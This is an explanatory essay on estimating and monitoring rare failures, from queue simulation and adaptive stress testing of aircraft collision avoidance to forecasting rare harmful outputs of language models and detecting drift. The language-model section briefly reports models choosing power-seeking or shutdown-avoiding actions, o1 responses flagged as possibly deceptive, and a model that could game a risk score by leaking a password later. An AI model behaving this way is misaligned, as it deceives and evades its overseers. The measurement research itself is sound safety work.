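Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. For example, the lender's review queue receives 90 cases a day and has capacity for 100. Its backlog is at least 22 cases about a tenth of the time, and each additional 22 cases makes a backlog about ten times rarer. The chance of a backlog of at least 132 cases at any given moment is therefore about one in a million.

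1. The tester simulates the queue 1,000 times and records the backlog at a random moment in each run.
2. The tester keeps the 100 runs with the largest backlogs. The smallest of these, about 22 cases, becomes the first threshold, and the chance of reaching it is about one in ten.
3. The tester makes small random changes to the inputs of those 100 runs, rejecting any change that takes a run back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 runs above it.
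4. The tester again keeps the 100 largest backlogs, which sets the next threshold at about 44 cases, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches 132.
5. The tester multiplies the six chances of one in ten, which gives one in a million.

This takes about 6,000 runs. The same number of random runs would have only a 0.6% chance of producing even one such backlog.

López and Azarbahram use a close relative of this method on simulated wireless networks. They pause each run when it crosses a threshold and continue several copies of it with fresh random inputs. For M runs at each stage and a chance p_k of passing stage k, they give an approximate formula:

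(relative error)² ≈ sum over all stages of (1 − p_k)/(p_k M)

For six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, with 1,000 runs per stage, the formula gives 6 × 0.9/100 = 0.054. The relative error is the square root of this, about 23%. Random simulation would need about 18.5 million runs to match that error. The formula ignores the dependence between stages, and the real error is probably larger because many later runs descend from the same few earlier ones.

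López and Azarbahram match their thresholds to phases such as normal operation, degraded service and failure to recover. The chance of passing each threshold then shows where the network is most likely to get worse.

Both versions need a measure that rises as failure approaches. A dormant software fault provides no such measure, because the runs with the largest backlogs would be no closer to triggering it than other runs.

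### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing can help when testers don't know which conditions are dangerous. A search program learns by trial and error to find the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X has since become an international standard.

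The search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as how the pilots fly before they respond to an instruction. It scores each run as follows:

- At every step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances lower the score.
- If the run ends without a failure, it subtracts the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.
- If the run ends in a failure, it adds a fixed reward.

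The subtraction guides the program towards failure even before it has found one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the reward for failure is large enough, the program is looking for the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that

maximise p(x₀) × p(x₁) × … × p(x_T), provided the run ends in failure

Without the probabilities, the search would be too easy, because a simulated driver can always cause a crash by swerving into the other lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash about the car they are testing.

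Lee and colleagues used a tree search, which returns more often to openings that have scored well but keeps trying new ones. The search only needs to set the simulator's random numbers and read the score. This was useful because the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the researchers couldn't see.

A failure meant that two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, the search and random simulation had the same computing time on a laptop. The search found more failures as that time increased, while random simulation found none. The search therefore needs much less computing time, but the comparison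 doesn't show how many random runs it would take to find as many failures.

Some of the failures were useful to engineers. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. In another, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and an instruction to climb at the same rate, so they got closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures required pilots to fly very aggressively, which Lee and colleagues considered extremely unlikely. The simulator made some of these look more likely than they are because it left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic.

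*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors, a scenario that *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) also describes. A search based on deep learning was more efficient than the tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. The study left more realistic pedestrians and a stricter definition of failure for later work, so engineers would still have to check which of the collisions it found a real car should have avoided.

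### Finding a failure and estimating how often it will happen

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the total chance of failure. Adaptive stress testing does the first two, while importance sampling and subset simulation do the third.

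Lee and colleagues started from positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then chose disturbances that made things worse, so the 18 failures in 100 encounters do not imply a failure rate of 18%. Even the exact probability of the most likely path to failure would not give the rate, because a system can fail in many other ways. If the most likely path has a chance of one in a billion, but a million other paths each have a chance of one in ten billion, the total is about one in 10,000.

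The developers of ACAS X estimated the rate separately, in a test on about six million simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues report that the chance of a near collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS, the older system. But a system with a lower average rate can still do worse in some encounters. Lee and colleagues ran both systems side by side and searched 2,700 starting positions for cases in which only one of them failed. They found cases in which only ACAS X failed for 10 starting positions, and cases in which only TCAS failed for 22. Engineers could use the same comparison after a software update to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

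Research on testing self-driving cars has concentrated on finding failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at one carmaker which problems mattered most to them. The two highest-rated questions were how to test driving software trained as a single system, and how to argue that such testing is complete. The researchers found 16 relevant studies on how to test this software, all about generating dangerous scenarios, but only one on how to argue that the testing is complete.

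### Reverse stress tests and deliberate faults

A reverse stress test starts with ruin rather than a shock and works backward to possible causes. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators began requiring many financial firms to run these tests.

Suppose a lender has $10 million of capital and loses an average of $50,000 on each bad loan, so 200 extra bad loans would ruin it. If a fault let through 20 a day, the staff would have ten working days to stop it. They can list what might cause such a fault, such as a corrupted feed of credit records or a bad software update, and check whether they would notice each one in time. From this they learn how much lead time a warning must give, but not how likely ruin is.

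Adaptive stress testing also starts from the failure, but it can use only causes that the simulator contains. People can name causes that nobody has programmed, such as a fraud, a lawsuit or a supplier's bankruptcy. But they can overlook an odd combination of ordinary events that a search program might find, so an operator can learn something from both people and the program.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Netflix does this with a program called Chaos Monkey, which randomly switches off some of the company's live servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Unlike a simulation, a test on a live system includes the real software, staff and undocumented connections. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that testing self-driving cars under equipment failures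 and other abnormal conditions calls for special techniques such as fault injection.

The test itself could cause the loss, so engineers have to keep it small and be able to stop it at once. The lender's software handles 10,000 applications in an eight-hour day. If an hour-long outage sent every application to the review team, the team would receive about 1,240 extra cases. With room for only ten extra cases a day, it would need about six months to clear them. The lender could start with a one-minute outage, which would add about 20 cases that the team could clear in two days, and still learn whether the applications reach the right people.

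### Official stress tests of AI in finance

A firm that tests only itself can miss the risk that other firms will fail with it. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell $1 billion of shares in a crisis, and the market can absorb $3 billion a day without a sharp fall in price. Each fund passes a test that counts only its own sales. If all ten try to sell on the same day because they rely on the same AI model, their orders will total $10 billion, more than three times what the market can absorb.

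In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, and that reliance on a few AI suppliers could turn one supplier's outage into a wider problem. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, though its recommendation isn't binding on either of them.

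The European Union has gone further with shared suppliers, though its rules cover technology in general. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to test their live systems with simulated cyberattacks, usually every three years. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers to finance, placing them under direct oversight. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. But a simulated attack on one bank does not show what would happen if a supplier failed for hundreds of banks at once. Measuring that would require a joint exercise in which many firms lose the same service on the same day.

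### When the simulator is wrong

All the simulation methods miss failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out, either because its makers did not imagine it or because they chose to simplify. The pilots in Lee and colleagues' simulator always obey ACAS X after a fixed delay. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The search could not have found that kind of accident, however long it ran, because the simulator had no controller and no pilot who kept disobeying.

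A simulator can also get the details wrong. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a simulator built to match. They tested a single neural network that steered from camera images, and a system with separate parts for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning and control. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer adds virtual objects to the car's sensor data.

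| Software and track | Failures on the real track | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Separate parts, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate parts, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
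| Separate parts, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard track, the simulator gave a false alarm for the single network, which failed all five simulated runs but succeeded in five real ones. It also missed the failures of the other software. When the researchers gave that software the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing on the real track. The cause was therefore poor detection, which the simulator had hidden by giving the car perfect sensor readings. The numbers are small, and a toy-sized car indoors is very different from a robotaxi, but the mismatch between simulated and real runs is hard to dismiss.

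Many studies don't check for mismatches between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality and 103 did not. The share that did could well be lower in driving research generally, because the review included only studies concerned with the problem. A direct comparison may also cover only part of the problem, since a simulated camera image can look realistic and still cause the software to make different mistakes than a real image would.

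*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, found that engineers in industry also worry that evidence from simulation does not always carry over to deployed vehicles. They saw realism as dependent on the purpose of the test. For example, a simulator with crude shadows may be good enough to test route planning but not to test a camera.

Defenders of simulation reply that the alternative is often no test at all. *Fail2Drive* (2026), which presents a set of simulated driving tests, argues that testing dangerous scenarios on a large scale in reality is often infeasible, and that simulation lets a tester change one thing and keep everything else the same. It does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. These are good reasons to use simulation to find weaknesses and compare systems, but they do not support a failure rate calculated from simulated crashes.

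Another response is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it happens in three different simulators. This should reduce false alarms, but it discards real failures that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce, and it misses failures that none of the three can reproduce. For example, if all three had given the small car perfect sensor readings, the car would have appeared safe in all of them.

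Mixed reality reproduced the small car's failures much better, but it needs a real car and runs in real time. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure requires three million random runs, which at one minute each would take one car nearly six years. Engineers could instead search in simulation and repeat only the most worrying scenarios in mixed reality. This would catch the false alarms, but not the failures that the simulation missed.

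Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what a car can physically do, so a car may fail a test that no car could pass. They also tested eight autopilots and found that most did not behave consistently enough for testers to assume, as they usually do, that software which passes a hard test will pass easier ones. A tester who tries only the worst conditions may therefore miss failures in moderate ones.

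Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS X staged 279 scripted encounters in real flights and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. The flights also revealed several performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, and the developers found they still had to change its traffic alerts and adjust how it tracked other aircraft.

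## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A tester can check a chatbot without a simulator by giving the real model the kinds of query that users will send, but matching the number of queries is difficult. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions every day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

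Suppose one query in ten million gets a seriously harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding one, but a service with a billion queries a day will give about 100 of them daily. If the test finds none, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful answers, which would allow three million a day. Larger tests soon become too expensive, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes for models that need to be right 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that level of reliability takes 300,000 answers without an error.

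### Measuring the chance of failure on each query

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same query can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful answer on another. Each query therefore has its own probability of failure, p. If p is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials of the query will produce no failures.

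Many queries that look safe still have some chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests that produced only safe answers would appear to have failed. But for one of the other models, the same judge found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the requests, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74%.

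Estimating a p of one in a million this way would take millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided that by choosing one harmful sentence for each topic. A tester can calculate the chance that the model writes that sentence by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token, without waiting for the model to write it. This understates the danger, because a model can phrase the same information in many other ways.

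### Extending a line to rarer queries

The forecast takes five steps.

1. Measure p for every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. With M test queries, the i-th highest gets a rarity of i/(M + 1), so the highest of 1,000 has a rarity of about one in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log(rarity) = a × score + b, to the ten highest scores.
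5. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. The distribution of the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three shapes, whatever distribution most of the values follow. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They checked it against data but didn't prove that the scores must follow it.

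For example, suppose the top 1% of test queries have a p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 in base 10. With this score, a straight line through them means that −log p shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the query | −log p (base 10) | p |
|---|---|---|
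| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a p of about one in 60. Other queries add to the risk, so if users send 100,000 queries once each, the line gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure. A tester who sent 1,000 queries once each would have had only about a one-in-6,000 chance of seeing a failure.

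Small errors in the measurements have a larger effect on the forecast the further the line is extended. If the top 0.1% had a p of one in 20,000 instead, the forecast would be one in 160, and if they had a p of one in 5,000, it would be one in 25. Using ten scores instead of two makes the line more stable, but Jones and colleagues warn that it still depends on which queries are in the test.

The same line can give a lead time. It reaches a p of one-half at about 2.4 billion queries, which would take more than six years at a million queries a day and less than three days at a billion. The risk grows over that time because the developer exposes the model to more queries, not because the model becomes more dangerous. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the line with live queries to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. However, 2.4 billion queries is more than six orders of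 magnitude beyond a test of 1,000, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

### How often the forecasts were right

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each of four Anthropic models, they used a much smaller sample to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the measured result. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

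The forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the baseline, which depends mostly on ordinary queries, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

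The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even such a miss may not matter, and the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. Larger tests reduced the error. For the worst of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 19 with 1,000.

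When high-risk queries were too rare to be expected in the test, the line forecast their frequency much more accurately than the baseline did. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the baseline. A modest underestimate of the worst scores can lead to a huge underestimate of how many queries pass a danger level.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated p from repeated answers and counted any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst p would exceed one-half. They also forecast how often a model would choose an undesirable action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, under various instructions from the company deploying it. The average error in p was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But these were multiple-choice questions,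 and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

Nobody appears to have delayed or changed a release because of one of these forecasts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites safety evaluations in which developers counted failures directly. For instance, OpenAI tested its o1 model on 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged 170 responses (0.17%) as possibly deceptive. This method doesn't work for failures too rare to appear in the test.

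### Why a rare kind of query defeats the line

The forecasts did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and defined p as the chance that the model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all of them. These results aren't independent, because the models came from only two families and were tested on prompts from the same collection. But the agreement is strong evidence that something about these prompts biases the forecast.

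In one example, chosen because the error was large, the researchers used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts:

- **Noise** comes from the particular queries in the test. The highest-scoring query is, on average, rarer than its rank suggests. With ten scores and the usual ranks, this tends to make the forecast too high.
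- **Curvature** appears when the true relationship isn't a straight line. It can make the forecast too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of query** makes the forecast too low. If the test contains only common kinds of query, the line describes only those.

A kind of query missing from the test is the hardest problem to correct. In the one-in-60 example, suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind whose probability of failure, p, is one-half. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The tester would then draw the same line and forecast a 10% chance of any failure among 100,000 queries. Those 100,000 queries would actually include about ten of the unusual kind and produce about five failures. The tester would need 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one unusual query. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the common queries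 contain no information about the unusual ones.

This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. For each topic, all their queries came from one model following one set of instructions. These queries were less varied than those of real users, so even a small test probably included most of the kinds of query in the larger set.

The earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described the usual tendency to overestimate as favourable to safety. The later version argues that this tendency is not a reliable safety margin because its size depends on the method and the model. A developer who wants a margin would do better to add one to an accurate forecast.

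### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for future use. They fit the line to the small set, measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

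A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the model's highest chance of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only the adjustments that would lower a query's risk score.

They tested this in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and on a simulated agent that crosses a grid with traps. In both, they made one dangerous kind of task so rare that the small test set usually missed it. The squared forecast error on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid, so the error itself shrank by factors of about eight and four, respectively.

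These results are less decisive than they look. On the grid, ordinary training to perform the task better reduced the squared error by a factor of 15. The new method had a clear advantage only after the researchers also corrected each forecast using past errors, when it reduced the squared error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. In the password game, ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, but both kinds of training reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving a risk so low that an accurate forecast of it is hardly necessary.

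Forecasting is harder when a model remains somewhat risky. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a gentler version of the training on the toxic prompts, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, making them a little under twice as accurate. The forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the model still answered normally. In earlier runs on these prompts, both their main method and ordinary safety training had made the model's replies collapse.

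Training on a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. The score covered only the first token of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none. But they tested only the kinds of task that the training had included. A developer can't use this method to prepare for a kind of query that nobody has thought of.

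### Estimating rare failures by sampling

Several papers from 2026 estimate a failure's probability by sampling instead of extending a line to rarer queries. Most estimate how often the model's random choices lead to failure on a single query. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often and weighting each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

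Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could raise or lower p by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one query may therefore not hold when another person words it differently. They then forecast the worst risk among queries they had set aside, with good results. But the test and set-aside queries both came from reworded versions of the same 309 requests, and the set-aside group was only about twice as large as the test group, so this was much easier than forecasting risk for new users.

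Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities, down to one in a billion. They chose events such as the appearance of a particular word so that they could check their estimates against separately calculated probabilities. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates on the smaller of their two models were within a factor of about 16 of the calculated values. They also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

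Another approach is to measure the failure in models where it is common and extrapolate back to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, did this with a series of models between the original and a less safe version. Reichherzer and colleagues use a single altered model and estimate how quickly the failure rate changes from the probabilities of that model's failed answers. They checked their estimates of 41 failure rates, mostly for insecure computer code, against direct counts. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the counts, including some for rates of a few in 100,000.

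In their comparison, importance sampling was slightly more accurate than extrapolation when the failure could take only one form. When it could take several, the altered model sometimes wrote none of the failing programs that the original wrote. In one such case, the importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. Other extrapolated estimates were further off, including one that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. Unseen forms of failure can cause errors here, just as unseen kinds of query can with Jones and colleagues' line.

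Schwarzer and Niekum also object that these methods deliberately cause many severe failures, which may be dangerous even in a test. This matters little when the failure is a bad line of code that nobody runs, but it could matter when the model has access to real systems.

Other researchers estimate how often a failure occurs across different inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare output into a series of less rare levels, much as subset simulation does for a queue. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates failure rates for a stated distribution of prompts without looking inside the model. It notes that OpenAI's simulation of how people will use a model is less precise for rarer behaviours.

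### Assumptions about future use

All these estimates depend on which queries people will send. They also apply to only one version of a model, so a developer has to repeat the measurements after an update.

| Work | What it estimates | What it assumes about future use | Longest task tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The worst of many queries | Future queries come from the same mix as the test | One answer |
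| Schwarzer and Niekum | The worst of many queries, after special training | New tasks are of kinds that the training included | Crossing a small simulated grid |
| Angell and colleagues | The chance of a harmful answer to one query | Users send that query, or others from the same mix | One answer |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The rate of a known failure | Users send the same prompts | A short piece of code |
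| Yang and colleagues | The chance of a defined event | Users send the same query | 50 tokens |

The assumption that the mix of queries stays the same is weakest when people are trying to make a model fail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries in response to the model, and that people may find new uses for it. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum tested a change in the mix by fitting the line to the mildest kind of attack and forecasting the worst of the others. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Special training corrected most of this, but only because it included examples of the stronger attacks.

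None of the five has been shown to work on long tasks in which AI agents use tools and take many steps with little supervision. Yang and colleagues were motivated by the risk that an agent might delete a company's database, but the longest outputs they studied had 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations and to models that reason before answering, but leave testing to future work.

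Rare failures are harder to forecast in long tasks. Small risks add up, so an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error at each of 200 steps has about a one-in-5,000 chance of making one during the task. Importance sampling also multiplies together a correction for every token. If the altered model's probabilities differed from the original's by 1% in the same direction at every token, the total correction would be a factor of about 1.6 after 50 tokens and more than 10^43 after 10,000. Real differences partly cancel, but the estimate can still depend on a handful of runs. The tester would also have to simulate how websites, files and people respond to the agent, because those responses affect its next step.

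If testers can't estimate the failure rate in advance, an operator can try to spot failing runs while they are under way. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether signs of a model's uncertainty could identify them on long research tasks. Early in a run, these signs did not predict whether it would fail. This held across 15 combinations of models and tests.

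## What monitoring of deployed systems detects

Forecasts made before release depend on a guess about which cases a system will receive. Once the system is in use, its operator can observe the actual cases. The operator can't use critical slowing down as a warning sign in software that decides each case separately, but can look for drift instead.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer

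*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Let x be the inputs, such as an applicant's age and income, and y the right answer, such as whether the applicant will repay.

- In **virtual drift**, the mix of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the chance of each answer for a given input, does not. A lender that advertises to students gets younger applicants, but a 22-year-old with a given income is as likely to repay as before.
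- In **real drift**, p(y|x) changes. Interest rates rise, and applicants who look just like last year's default more often.

The lender can detect virtual drift the same day, because the inputs arrive with each application, but it needs outcomes to detect real drift. If it defines a bad loan as one that defaults within a year, it can't fully judge January's decisions until the following January. At 10,000 applications a day, its software will have made more than three million more decisions by then. The lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, point out that much research on drift nevertheless assumes that the right answers are available immediately.

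Automation can also remove the people who used to supply the right answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that when radiologists stop reading X-rays, hospitals can no longer audit discrepancies in the reports. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. If they found no missed abnormalities in 600 of these, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of "normal" results that are wrong. A lender could likewise approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its software would decline, and accept the extra losses in order to learn how many of them repay.

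### The population stability index

Lenders often measure changes in their inputs with the population stability index. They sort applicants into groups and compare each group's current share (actual) with its share when they built the model (expected):

index = sum over all groups of (actual − expected) × ln(actual/expected)

Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to be under 40, and now 60% are. The population stability index is 0.10 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.10) × ln(0.4/0.5), which is 0.018 + 0.022, or about 0.04. Under the customary thresholds in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The share of applicants under 40 would have to rise to about 66% to reach the lower threshold and 74% to reach the higher one.

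Now suppose the mix stays at 50/50, but the default rate among younger applicants doubles. Each group's actual share still equals its expected share, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the index is exactly zero. It can't detect a change in outcomes when the mix of applicants stays the same, however much money the lender is losing. A high index can be harmless if the model predicts defaults as accurately for the new mix as for the old one.

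The usual alarm levels don't depend on the number of cases, a weakness that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* also discusses. With ten groups and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, which is close to the level for a serious alarm, and 0.045 for 200 cases.

### How often drift alarms are wrong

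Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested the index on 30 simulated days of data without drift, with the alarm set at 0.2. The index gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, on 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. Singh then gradually changed the ages in the data over ten days and compared the index with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

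| Final change in age (years) | Days from onset to first alarm, stability index | Days from onset to first alarm, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

These delays are measured from the start of the drift. They give the operator advance warning only if the harm comes after the alarm, and the experiment didn't measure harm. At 1.6 false alarms per 30 days, the index would also raise about 19 false alarms in a year without drift.

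The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave only 0.2 false alarms in 30 days, which is suspiciously few, because at the 5% level Singh used it should give about 1.5 on a single input. Singh also claims that using a stricter threshold to account for testing many inputs greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The finding about batch size is more convincing, because theory predicts that small batches will cause false alarms.

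Knowing every outcome immediately doesn't solve the problem either. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors that monitor a model's errors and receive the correct answer after each prediction. On one simulated stream with gradual drift, one of them, DDM, gave a false alarm about once in 238,000 cases when monitoring one simple model and about once in 1,400 with another. It missed 70% of the changes with the first model and 40% with the second. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector's published error rates will hold for a different model.

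Across 16 data sets, the detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift, which makes them less suited to finding risk that builds up slowly. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) had already found that detectors of this kind gave false alarms when a change was spread over a long period. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) warns that its measure of delay counts only the changes that a detector caught. A detector that catches only a tenth of the changes can therefore still have a short average delay.

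### How models age

Operators sometimes assume that a model which worked at launch will keep working. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested this by combining four standard types of model with 32 sets of data on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on one year of data and measuring its error some time later:

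relative error = mean squared error after the wait / mean squared error at deployment

Quality declined with age in 91% of the pairs. Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one data set, a neural network performed well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the median error stayed low but the gap between good and bad results widened, so an operator who watched only typical cases would have noticed little.

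Vela and colleagues concluded that drift in the data couldn't fully explain the decline, partly because they had chosen data without abrupt changes. But they looked for these changes in the quantity the models predicted. Its relation to the inputs can change even when its own values look steady, so some of the decline may have been due to real drift. They also didn't test whether any alarm would have caught the abrupt failures in time.

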